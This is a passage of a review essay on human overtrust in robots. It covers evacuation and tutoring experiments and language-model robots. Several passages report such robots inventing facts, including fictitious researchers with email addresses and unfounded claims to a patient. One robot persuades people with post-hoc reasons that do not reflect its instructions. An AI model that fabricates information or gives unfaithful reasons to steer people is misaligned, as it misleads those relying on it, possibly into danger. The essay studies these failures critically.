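Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, collected 1,048 exit choices from 131 people in a virtual metro station on fire. Fire wardens' instructions and other people's movements both affected these choices, and the wardens' influence varied with how much authority they seemed to have. The "emergency robot" message in the office simulation also appealed to authority, but its 10-point advantage over the bare request could easily be due to chance.

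*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the design with the most harmful guidance. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset and tour university buildings with a talking robot, which makes two obvious navigation errors. The robot also tells them they may use any exit they see. After gunfire breaks out, it recommends hiding and finally tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the shooter, although they have seen other people escape through nearby exits. Following the robot is therefore a real mistake, unlike in the office simulation.

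Holbrook and colleagues compare a more humanlike robot with a less humanlike one, and add a third condition in which the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites an experiment in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more humanlike, and several others in which a humanlike design made no significant difference. Both of Holbrook's robots that stay on give the same poor recommendations, so the experiment can show whether a more humanlike body draws people towards the shooter, but not whether a spoken reason does.

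## Experiments with robots that argue aloud

Robots in evacuation experiments mostly guide people without giving reasons. In classrooms and laboratories, researchers have tested robots that argue, to find out whether a robot can change someone's mind. A person usually answers a question, hears the robot disagree and then answers again, so researchers can count how often people abandon their own choice, as the visitor does if she turns away from the exit sign. But the people in these experiments are not in danger and don't have to hurry.

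### A robot tutor with two wrong answers

González-Oliveras and colleagues tested 40 Swedish high-school students, one at a time, with a Furhat, a tabletop robot head with an animated face. A screen next to it showed eight statements about electric circuits, a topic the students had covered in class. For each statement, the student first chose "true" or "false" on the screen. The robot asked what the student had answered, gave its own answer and supported it with four arguments. The student then answered again, without learning which answer was correct. The robot ran without an operator, but the researchers had scripted its arguments.

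The robot argued for the right answer on six statements and for the wrong one on two. The researchers picked easy statements for the wrong answers so that more students would disagree with the robot. One of these statements involved a single bulb in series with a pair of bulbs. Citing Ohm's law, the robot said that more current would flow through the pair and make it shine brighter. In fact, the single bulb gets all the current, and the pair has to share it. A student who knew the material could have found this mistake by looking at the circuit on the screen, but the visitor has nothing comparable to look at.

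Students who disagreed with the robot usually switched to its answer. They did so in 83 of 94 cases (88%) when the robot was right and in 34 of 45 cases (76%) when it was wrong. The gap of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The next table, calculated from the published counts, also includes the students who agreed with the robot from the start.

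| | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the robot's, when it was right | 146 of 240 (61%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Same as the robot's, when it was wrong | 35 of 80 (44%) | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Difference | 17 points | 9 points |
| Correct answers overall | 191 of 320 (60%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |

The robot raised the students' overall accuracy from 60% to 75%, matching its own accuracy. On the two statements where it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 56% to 14%, a drop that a teacher looking only at the average score would miss. Thirty of the 40 students ended up with the wrong answer to both statements, and only one got both right.

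Students' knowledge of circuits, which the researchers estimated mostly from a test a month earlier, had no detectable relationship with how often they gave way to the robot. Their response to the first disagreement was a better predictor. The 32 students who gave way in that disagreement did so in 94% of later ones on average, compared with 58% for the seven who held out. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that resisting once makes people more confident in themselves and less impressed by the robot. Some students may also have been harder to persuade from the beginning.

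In a questionnaire after the session, students tended to say the robot was less convincing on the statements it had got wrong. They may have had doubts at the time and gone along with it anyway. But the questionnaire contained a hint that the robot had made mistakes, so some of these doubts may have come later.

All the students heard the robot's arguments as well as its answer, so the experiment can't show how much the arguments added. Some students may have switched simply because the robot disagreed with them, or because it looked at them and asked whether they agreed.

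### Students who often use language models

Students who used language models more than average adopted the robot's wrong answers 71% more often than the other students (p = 0.038). González-Oliveras and colleagues conclude that familiarity with AI may make people more susceptible to its mistakes.

This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested so many traits. The questionnaire before the session had about two dozen questions on personality, learning, trust and attitudes to AI. For each trait, the researchers compared students above and below the average, once for the robot's right answers and once for its wrong ones. Of these nearly 50 comparisons, two or three should have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and five did. Correcting for two dozen traits would lower the threshold to about 0.002, and the p-value for language-model use is well above that.

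On the other hand, the researchers had predicted this result from an earlier exploratory study, so it is more credible than if they had only noticed it afterwards. Even if the result is real, frequent use of language models may not be the cause. Students who find schoolwork hard might both use chatbots more and accept help from a robot more quickly.

### Certainty in words, voice and face

The researchers varied how certain the robot seemed on four of the six statements where it was right. To seem certain, the robot used words such as "evidently", spoke 10% faster than usual, looked straight at the student and nodded slowly. To seem uncertain, it ended its sentences with "right?", spoke 10% slower, paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. To check that the difference was noticeable, they showed short clips to 59 people, who rated the robot's certainty from 1 to 7. The certain version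 averaged 5.50, a neutral one 4.45 and the uncertain one 2.86.

Students who disagreed with the robot switched to its answer in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. These percentages match 17 of 18, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14 cases, so the comparison between certain and uncertain includes only five cases in which students did not switch. A simple test of 17 out of 18 against 10 out of 14 gives a p-value of about 0.14, while the paper reports 0.001 from a statistical model that adjusts for ability and difficulty. A result that depends this much on the method of analysis needs confirmation from a larger experiment.

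A bigger limitation is that the researchers varied the robot's certainty only when it was right. When it was wrong, it always behaved neutrally, so the experiment does not show whether people accept more wrong answers from a robot that seems certain. On the two statements where the robot was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 58 points if it had seemed certain on the preceding statements and by 29 points if it had seemed uncertain. This hints that seeming certain might have such an effect, but the researchers found no significant effect of the robot's earlier manner on how often students gave in to it.

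González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that robots show doubt when their information may be unreliable. This helps only if the robot shows doubt mostly when it is wrong. In their experiment the uncertain robot was right, so the students who were not persuaded by it kept a wrong answer. A guide robot that hesitated over a correct warning about smoke could do similar harm.

A robot with an ordinary synthetic voice and a steady gaze may also seem more certain than its designers intend. The people who watched the clips rated the neutral version slightly above the midpoint of the scale. When 23 researchers with experience of the Furhat rated clips from the actual sessions on a five-point scale, they gave the neutral version 3.91 and the certain one 4.39, a difference that could be due to chance.

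The effect was larger than in the screen experiment, where confident wording hardly changed agreement. But the robot's words, voice and face all changed together, so it is unclear which of them influenced the students.

### A robot that disagreed at random

The students might have given way without hearing any arguments, as an experiment with a robot that offered little more than its opinion suggests many people do. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify targets in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

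A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and its responses were random. It might say it thought the image had contained an enemy symbol, but it gave no argument.

In the first experiment, 135 university students reversed their answers in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, so a robot disagreeing at random was wrong in about 72% of its disagreements. After it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their answers in 67.3% of the rounds with a disagreement, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

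Participants could no longer see the symbols when the robot spoke, and they were unsure of their answers. In the first experiment, those who reversed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people believed the robot was competent and were not merely deferring to it. But participants rated the robot's intelligence at the end, so some may have rated it highly because they had already followed it.

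The second experiment compared three virtual agents. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. A humanlike body therefore made no visible difference once the machine could talk and respond to people's choices.

People followed these robots slightly less often than the robot tutor that gave wrong guidance, at 58% to 67% compared with 76%. But we can't learn much about the value of arguments from this difference, because remembering a symbol is so unlike working out a circuit. Measuring what a reason adds requires testing the same task with and without the reason.

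### A robot that contradicted someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, made that comparison by showing 176 people videos of a Furhat robot acting as a family's health assistant, filmed from a fictional user's point of view. The robot said it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered the medication time as 5 p.m. For half of the participants, the robot only stated the time. For the other half, it also described a system record, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, and said the latest schedule gave 4 p.m. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

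With the explanation, 52 of 88 people (59%) chose the robot's time, compared with 61 of 88 (69%) without it. This 10-point decrease has a standard error of about 7 points, so the explanation may have had no effect, but it seems unlikely to have increased the share by more than about 4 points. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference in people's trust ratings.

The explanation did change what people blamed for the disagreement. Without it, half of them thought the most likely cause was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering the time, and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought someone else had changed the information. Of those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who suspected that someone else had changed the information.

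This explanation gave people a reason to doubt the robot, because anyone in the family might have used the shared account. The sentence about smoke gives no such reason. If the robot added that its information came from a building map that several people could edit, the visitor might wonder who had edited it.

The scenario does not settle which time was correct, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. People were choosing for a fictional user and faced no consequences. The table shows how often people followed the robots in these experiments after a disagreement.

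| Experiment | Where the robot was | What supported its answer | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Oliveras and colleagues, robot wrong | In the room | Four arguments | 76% |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues, robot right | In the room | Four arguments | 88% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | In the room or on a screen | Nothing | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | On a screen | Nothing | 67% |
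| Wang and colleagues, with explanation | On video | A system record | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues, without explanation | On video | Nothing | 69% |

More than half of the people followed the robot in every row, even where it gave no reason. None of the rates is close to 100%, so an explanation could still have raised them noticeably, unlike in the evacuations of real buildings.

### Reasons that don't suit a robot

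An explanation that works when a person gives it may fail when a robot does. In Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, 292 Americans read about a stranger offering them a cookie and saw a picture of the stranger, who was either a human or a small humanoid robot. The stranger explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. In half of the stories, the stranger also offered the participant $2 to eat the cookie.

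People rated this explanation's plausibility at 5.45 out of 7 when the human gave it and 2.75 when the robot did. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the stranger and the less often they accepted the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that robots should give reasons that match what people think robots can do.

However, the researchers used the same explanation throughout and only measured how plausible people found it. Participants also decided about the cookie before they rated the explanation, so those who had accepted may have rated it as more plausible to justify their choice. The paper also reports that people were more likely to accept a cookie from the robot than from the human, once its statistical model accounted for plausibility. The results therefore show that people who found the reason implausible were more likely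 to refuse, but they don't establish that the reason caused the refusal.

If it did, a language-model robot could run into the same problem, because its model has learned mostly from text that people wrote. "I've just come down those stairs and could hardly breathe" would be absurd from a robot on wheels, though it would be a strong warning from a colleague. "The smoke detector in the stairwell has gone off" would suit the robot much better. Lebrun and colleagues also found that people trusted the robot more than the human to be competent and reliable, so a false claim about a sensor might be especially convincing from a robot.

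Two other studies found that people doubted robots' morals or motives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advice on ethical decisions in the military, people often questioned whether the robot understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments in which humanlike robots seemed less sincere when they tried to persuade customers. These doubts may matter less in a fire, because whether there is smoke in a stairwell is not a moral question, and the visitor has no obvious reason to think that the robot gains anything by sending her to the loading bay.

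### Robots that make obvious mistakes

The theory of raised expectations predicts that an engaging robot loses more trust when it makes a mistake. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested a version of this idea with the robot Pepper. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and said the same things to the rest without moving.

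Each man had three sessions of conversation and joint decisions. In one task, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for a different one. In another task, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could then revise his ranking. Pepper argued sensibly in the first two sessions. In the third, it gave illogical reasons, made irrelevant remarks, interrupted and asked the man to repeat himself.

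Pepper's influence, measured by how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell by more than half in the third session. The robot tutor, by contrast, kept persuading students when its arguments were wrong. This is probably because the men could tell that something was wrong, while the students heard competent-sounding physics and got no feedback, so bad reasons may put people off only if they sound bad.

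The men may also have been reacting to the interruptions rather than the reasoning, since all the errors came together. Those errors came in the last session, when the men had already spent a long time with Pepper. Topoglu and colleagues report that analyses with a different order gave small effects in the same direction, so the order probably doesn't explain everything.

Accounts of the study differ on whether mistakes reduced trust more when the robot was expressive. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive robot. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, which the researchers wrote, reports that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that the difference was in how people's brains responded.

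With the expressive robot, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain that help people notice broken norms and work out what others intend. The hormone oxytocin, which people often associate with bonding, also rose. Men with higher oxytocin levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. According to Drexel University, men who trusted the robot less also tended to be less influenced by it in their decisions, but only when it was expressive. The university describes these analyses as exploratory, and all the participants were men.

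If the robot in the corridor makes no mistakes before its false sentence about smoke, the visitor has had no warning that it can be wrong, and any pleasant conversation beforehand may have made her more willing to listen.

### A robot in the room

The claim that robots deepen overtrust depends partly on whether a robot's physical presence makes it more persuasive. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, concluded that robots were more persuasive, and that people saw them more positively, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. The survey assessed the direction of the effects but did not estimate their average size, so it doesn't show how much more often people would follow a robot that was present.

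In one of the best-known experiments, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot suggested throwing books in the trash, and people were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. On ordinary tasks, people readily cooperated with both versions. Like the request to trash books, a request to walk away from a lit exit sign is arguably strange, so this result may be more relevant to the visitor than most.

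Holbrook and colleagues expected to find the same advantage. In their first experiment, half of the participants had a humanoid robot, 1.75 metres tall, standing two metres away. The others saw an animated version of the same height on a wall, with identical speech and movements. Participants with the physical robot rated it as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86), but they were not detectably more likely to reverse their decisions when it disagreed.

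This result doesn't rule out an effect of physical presence. The margin of error is so wide that presence could have changed the robot's influence, measured in odds, by a factor of three in either direction. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that both versions were so humanlike that a real body could add little. Participants were looking at pictures on a wall, so neither robot could do what a guide can, such as block a corridor or start walking.

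Newer reviews make it look less certain that robots in the room have a general advantage over robots on a screen. A pooled analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants found no significant overall difference between the two in acceptance or trust. However, acceptance mostly reflects people's attitudes rather than whether they comply.

The benefit of a body may depend on the robot's job. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review, notes that a robot that moves objects needs a body, but the advantage is less clear for one that only interacts socially. A robot guide falls between the two, because it can deliver its sentence about smoke through a loudspeaker but needs a body to lead the way.

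The experiments on presence compare a physical robot with another version of the same robot. They don't compare robots that give reasons with robots that don't, so even a clear advantage for physical robots would not show that their reasons are more persuasive. A body could make a reason more believable, perhaps because people assume that a robot standing near the stairwell has detected the smoke itself. It could also make the reason less important, if people follow a robot in the room whatever it says. Explanations would then have a larger effect when the robot appears on a screen.

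### Hearing a reason instead of reading it

A listener, unlike a reader, can't go back over a sentence or stop to think. Students who disagreed with the robot tutor heard four arguments in a row, and had to spot a wrong step before the next argument began. But no group read the same arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether hearing them made the mistakes harder to find.

The second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues provides the closest comparison between speech and text. People reversed their answers in 68.9% of disagreements with the machine that spoke and 65.1% of those with the machine that used a text box. The 3.8-point gap has a standard error of at least 2.3 points, but the difference is significant in the paper's statistical model, which also includes the rounds in which the machine agreed. The talking machine also reacted to people's choices and repeated its objections,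 while the other only displayed its verdict, so this responsiveness, rather than the voice, could explain the extra persuasion. Neither machine gave reasons, so the experiment did not test whether a false argument is more persuasive when spoken. Experiments that run one language model through text, a voice and a robot come closer to testing that.

Speech could change the effect of a reason in several ways. Extending the earlier formula for reasons that backfire helps to separate them. Let $h$ be the share of people who take in the reason at all. As before, $d$ is the share of them who notice that it is false, $g$ is the gain in following among those who don't, and $l$ is the loss among those who do:

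$$\text{explanation effect} = h\,[(1-d)\,g - d\,l]$$

Suppose again that $g$ is 15 and $l$ is 45. If everyone reads a written argument and 20% notice the flaw, the argument raises the rate of following by 3 points. If 70% of listeners catch the spoken version and 10% of those notice the flaw, the increase is 6.3 points. If a loud alarm lets only 30% catch it, and 10% of those still notice the flaw, the increase is 2.7 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that speech can make a false argument more or less effective, depending on whether listeners miss only the flaw or the whole argument.

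Rereading the sentence about smoke would not reveal a flaw. For a claim this short, $d$ depends on what the visitor can see around her, and is probably much the same for speech and text. Speech would then lower $h$, because some people would not hear the robot over the alarm, and could raise $g$ by making the claim more convincing to those who do hear it.

A voice can signal certainty through speed, pauses and intonation, as the robot tutor's did. People use such signals because a human speaker who hesitates is often unsure. With a language-model robot, hesitation may not be linked to uncertainty. The speech-to-speech software that Studerus and colleagues built for Pepper fits the intonation to a sentence's content, so Pepper could give an invented report of smoke in the same urgent, assured voice as a true one.

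## Studies of robots whose speech comes from a language model

During an ordinary conversation, a language-model robot can make a false statement that nobody planned, whereas a scripted robot makes one only if an experimenter has written it. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* dates the first studies of language-model robots to 2023. To detect overreliance, researchers have to know when the robot's advice is wrong and record whether people act on it. None of the early studies described here did both, but they show how people respond to such a robot and what kinds of things it makes up.

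### One model as text, voice and robot

Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, compared three versions of an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. The first version communicated by text, the second was the robot Pepper, and the third used Pepper's voice with the robot hidden behind a screen. Because the second and third versions had the same synthetic voice, the voice could not explain any difference between them. Each of the 32 participants did one of four tasks three times, once with each version.

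People made up a story with the agent, chose what to pack for a trip, haggled over a second-hand item or prepared a café drink. The drink task is the most relevant to the robot in the corridor, because only the agent knew the recipe and people had to follow its instructions. Four participants said that Pepper's presence and social cues made them more receptive to what it told them. One wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me". If Pepper had named a wrong ingredient, they might well have added it. The researchers measured people's ratings of the agent, their satisfaction, the length of their messages and the number of failures, but not whether people followed wrong instructions.

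Failures included interruptions, misheard speech and hallucinations, which are statements that make no sense or don't fit the information the model has. The voice version had the most failures, followed by the robot and then text. Because the count combines all kinds of failure, it is a poor measure of how often the model said something false. All three versions used the same language model, so speech recognition probably caused much of the difference between speech and text. People were more satisfied with text than with the voice, and they did not rate the robot detectably more intelligent than the other versions.

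Participants noticed some errors in logic. When one asked what to bring on a ski trip, Pepper suggested a baking tray to ski on, and the participant felt less of a connection with it afterwards. Another said that the agent knew facts without knowing that they made no sense. The baking tray suggestion is obviously wrong, but a wrong step in an unfamiliar recipe could easily go unnoticed.

In the story task, four people felt uncomfortable when Pepper waited for them to speak. One reported saying "more random stuff" to the robot than in text because it seemed to expect an immediate answer. Kim, Lee and Mutlu attribute this discomfort partly to the robot's fluent speech, which made people think of it as smart. A visitor who feels the same pressure might agree with a guide robot before thinking, but this is only a guess because making up a story is very different from leaving a building.

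One person also complained about having to wait for Pepper to finish its long answers and then not remembering what it had said. An explanation is unlikely to persuade people who forget it or stop listening.

These comments come from only about eight people per task. The researchers had also shown everyone examples of disagreeing with the agent before the tasks began. People who meet a robot during a fire alarm will not have had this preparation and may defer to it more.

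### Persuasion without a right answer

*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* describes a pilot experiment that recorded what people decided. Twelve people divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, a Pepper robot running on a version of GPT-4 tried to persuade them to change it. They followed its suggestion in 22 of 36 attempts (61%).

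Pepper had standing instructions to argue for whichever charity the participant had given the least. It told one participant that a health charity deserved more money because health crises were urgent. If the participant had divided the money differently, Pepper would presumably have made an equally reasonable case for protecting the environment. Its reasons were therefore post-hoc and, if Pepper kept to its instructions, also unfaithful, but most participants went along with them.

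Pepper gave a reason in almost every attempt, so we don't know how many people would have complied without one. It also asked for little, such as moving 10 of the 100 francs, and people may have agreed to be polite. The main limitation is that the charities didn't exist, so there was no correct way to divide the money and the experiment could measure only compliance, not overreliance.

Participants followed the robot's suggestion most often for the meal (9 of 12), then for the lessons (7) and the charities (6). People may welcome advice about food, but the order of the tasks could also explain the difference, because the meal always came last, when participants were more used to the robot and said they trusted it more. What participants said about the robot's influence did not reliably match what they did. One of the two who found Pepper unpersuasive had followed all three of its suggestions.

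The pilot also showed that fluent replies can hide a misunderstanding. Pepper's software misheard at least part of 92 of the 234 things people said to it. In about two thirds of these cases, people didn't notice because the reply suited the conversation anyway. If the visitor asked whether the east stairwell was clear and the robot heard "west", it could give a sensible answer about the wrong stairwell, and she would have no reason to ask again.

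Pepper also followed its instructions unevenly. It was supposed to keep arguing for its suggestion, and with one person it did so even after two clear refusals. With two others it stopped trying to persuade them, even though one asked for its opinion. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that a robot using a language model will make the same argument to everyone.

Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026), in *Never say never*, gained more control by using neither a physical robot nor a human listener. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 to play a robot that accompanies an elderly patient to physiotherapy. The patient's lines were always the same: he or she was not in the mood, was still not in the mood, had a sore knee and finally seemed to have the flu. The researchers generated 14 dialogues, varying the information the model was given about its own personality, the patient and the situation.

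In every dialogue, the model stopped urging the patient to attend once the patient mentioned the flu. It was less careful about the knee. In most dialogues it suggested that an adjusted session might help, and in three it strongly recommended one, although it had no information about what was wrong with the knee. Vonschallen and colleagues warn that such a claim could be false and could harm a patient. In another dialogue the model warned that missing a session might set back the patient's progress, although none of the instructions had mentioned any progress.

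The researchers then asked 27 people in Switzerland to read five of the dialogues and rate whether each message would have convinced them. People found messages more persuasive when they seemed more assertive, with a very high standardised coefficient of 0.74. However, one of the four questions about assertiveness was whether the message was motivating, which is almost the same as whether it was persuasive, so some of this relationship comes from the wording of the questionnaire. Nobody had to decide whether to go to therapy, and the Pepper pilot shows that people can misjudge how easily they give way. The study therefore identifies a style that people think would persuade them, but it could not detect overreliance.

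### Invented statements

*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) collects short first-person accounts of failures from robot developers, including the clearest example of a robot making things up. One team was building a robot for public transport. A hidden operator controlled it, and the team hoped a language model could answer passengers' unexpected questions faster than the operator could type.

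In testing, the developers asked the robot why it was in the vehicle, and it consistently invented details about the experiment. When they asked who was running the experiment, it gave the names and email addresses of researchers who did not exist. It also volunteered research questions that nobody had mentioned to it. The developers recognised all this as false but realised that passengers would not. They went back to typing the answers by hand, despite the long delays, so no passenger heard the false answers or could act on them.

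The developers told the model not to make up details about the experiment. But they used it to handle questions they had not foreseen, so they could not write a rule for each one. For a guide robot, "Why can't I take the stairs?" could be such a question, unless its designers have connected it to the building's smoke detectors.

Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, counted such inventions in conversations with participants. Half of their 34 participants talked to a robot running on GPT-4o-mini, and the other half to the same robot controlled by a human. The robot handled packages and answered questions about a university building, using a document with fictional details. It was instructed to stick to the document.

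The model never gave a wrong answer to a question about something in the document. When a question fell outside the document, the model should have replied that it lacked the information, but in 8 of 64 interactions it invented an answer. The rate of invented answers to such questions could be much higher than one in eight, because many of the interactions may not have included a question outside the document, and Hriscu and colleagues do not report how many did.

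For evacuation, which questions a robot gets wrong matters more than how many. A robot can find out from a document where the stairs are, but not whether they are full of smoke right now. It could answer routine questions about a building correctly for months, earn people's trust, and then make up an answer on the day of a fire.

In the study by Hriscu and colleagues, the AI's invented answers made no visible difference to whether participants recognised it as an AI. Participants did so in six of the eight cases with invented answers (75%), compared with about 78% of all their interactions with the AI. They also took the human operator for an AI 74% of the time, so they said "AI" in about three quarters of cases, whoever they were talking to. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the hallucinations clearly revealed the AI, and suggest that people can notice them. Even someone who realised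 that an AI was speaking would not necessarily know that its answer was false. The researchers did not ask about this or record whether anyone acted on an invented answer.

A third example is *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025), in which 58 people assembled a structure from plastic pipes, asking a robot arm for the parts they needed. For half of them, the arm also made small talk written by GPT-4o. One participant asked the arm whether it was the robot they often saw near an archway in another building. The arm replied, "Yes, that's likely me. I'm often around here."

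The robot had no information about where it was. Its claim could have been true by luck, and its instructions had invited it to make up facts about itself, so this is weaker evidence than the example of the invented researchers. The exchange still shows how readily a model can accept a suggestion in someone's question. If the visitor asks, "Is there smoke on the stairs?", her question gives the robot a reason it can repeat.

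Some participants also felt social pressure to keep talking. One felt bad about stopping the conversation after finishing the task, and another said afterwards that they could have just told the robot to hand over the part. All 29 people in the small-talk group responded to the robot's chat, and they took longer to finish than the other group, mainly because they spent more time not working. Such a delay could be dangerous in a fire. However, feeling obliged to answer a robot is different from feeling obliged to obey it, and this robot gave no advice that people could wrongly follow.

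Pineda and colleagues used the language model only for chat. The software recognised requests for pipes by their keywords and confirmed them with phrases the researchers had written. A guide robot could use the same division, with fixed sentences for directions and a language model for everything else. This would prevent the model from choosing the wrong exit. But someone who asked why they should go that way might still get an invented reason, in the same voice as the approved instruction.

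### Checking explanations against behaviour

Engineers are trying to reduce made-up explanations by giving the language model a record of what the robot did. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes systems that give the model the robot's logs or its behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines the robot's next action. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) proposes using an ontology, a structured description of the things a robot deals with and how they are related.

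Such records give the model accurate information, but they don't ensure that its explanation will be accurate. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees a match between the model's explanation and the reasoning in the behaviour tree. It also cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than those made by filling in a fixed template. Language-model prose is therefore not always more convincing than plain wording.

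*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how often a model hallucinated when explaining an artificial agent's behaviour from different kinds of records. Hallucinations were far less common when the model received the agent's decision path, meaning the steps that led to its action. When the model received information about states instead, it sometimes hallucinated more than when it received no description of the behaviour. Without any description, the model's explanations were more cautious and assumed less, but were also less accurate.

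This fits the earlier suggestion that a robot with a floor plan but no smoke detector could be more dangerous than one with no information about the building. However, the experiment tested explanations of an agent's behaviour, not claims about a building.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) comes closer to studying a robot at work. Its researchers generated explanations from a digital twin, a simulated copy of an assistive robot that contained the real robot's models of the world and of its own actions. Some of the test images came from the robot's camera in a laboratory kitchen. A human and a language model judged whether the explanations were accurate. The study does not show what people do when an explanation is wrong.

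A method from text-only research could test faithfulness more directly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies which concepts in a question most influence a model's answer and compares them with those mentioned in the model's explanation. A researcher could remove the smoke reading from a guide robot's input and see whether the robot still points to the loading bay. If it does, smoke was probably not why it pointed there, even if its explanation cites smoke.

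Most of the robots in these studies used language models that are now old, and newer models may invent less. But better models do not automatically give more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved with size in one family of models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Making models reason for longer improved faithfulness only to a limited extent.

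Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* that robots should adapt their explanations to each person's abilities, emotional state and background. They recommend designing explanations with the people who will hear them, and note that elaborate ones may work less well for someone who is upset or overloaded. They also criticise post-hoc explanations as "performative rationalisations" that hide the values built into a model.

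Their remedy could make this problem worse. All 12 participants in the Pepper pilot thought the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them, and an earlier experiment with a text-based agent found that such knowledge did increase persuasion. Adapting a true warning to a frightened visitor would help her, but the same skill would make an invented warning harder to resist. Gestures raise a similar problem. Mazzola and colleagues suggest that bodily cues consistent with a robot's intentions can help people understand it, but if the robot mistakenly intends to send people to the loading bay, its gestures will reinforce its wrong directions.

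### Wrong guidance outside the laboratory

Doğan and colleagues say that robots that use language models already work as shop assistants and museum guides. A well-documented case of people following wrong directions from one of these robots would be valuable evidence, but a lack of published cases would be very little evidence that the robots are safe.

One reason is that researchers tend not to publish failures. Axelsson and colleagues observe that reports on robots cover intended behaviour more consistently than breakdowns, which researchers may dismiss as outliers or not worth reporting. The failures that do become known are often obvious when they happen. In another of their accounts, a supermarket robot recommended a wine but could not tell the customer where to find it. The customer complained, ignored the recommendation and chose a bottle without help. If the robot had confidently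 praised an unsuitable wine, the customer might have bought it and left satisfied.

People who follow wrong advice often never find out that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people received advice from a language model and, in some conditions, learned whether it had been correct. Without this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right four times. When people learned about all four errors, the model still persuaded them 61% of the time if they had been unsure of their own answer. Its influence fell to about the level of chance only when they had been very confident.

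Someone who follows a robot out through the loading bay and gets away unhurt may never learn that the stairs were clear. She might even recommend the robot to others. To see how few reports this could produce, let $N$ be the number of instructions that robots give, $w$ the share that are wrong, $f$ the share of wrong instructions that people follow, and $r$ the chance that someone recognises and reports the mistake:

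$$\text{expected reports} = N\,w\,f\,r$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that robots give 10,000 instructions and 1% of them are wrong. If people follow 60% of the wrong ones, 60 people will go the wrong way. If one in a hundred of those cases is reported, the expected number of reports is only 0.6, and more than half the time there will be none.

Studies of language-model robots show that a robot in the room can invent a plausible statement, and that people often change a decision when such a robot gives them a reason. A robot could lead someone into danger in either way. The studies do not provide a figure for $f$, because they did not measure how often people would follow an invented reason in the wrong direction.

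## The experiment that is missing

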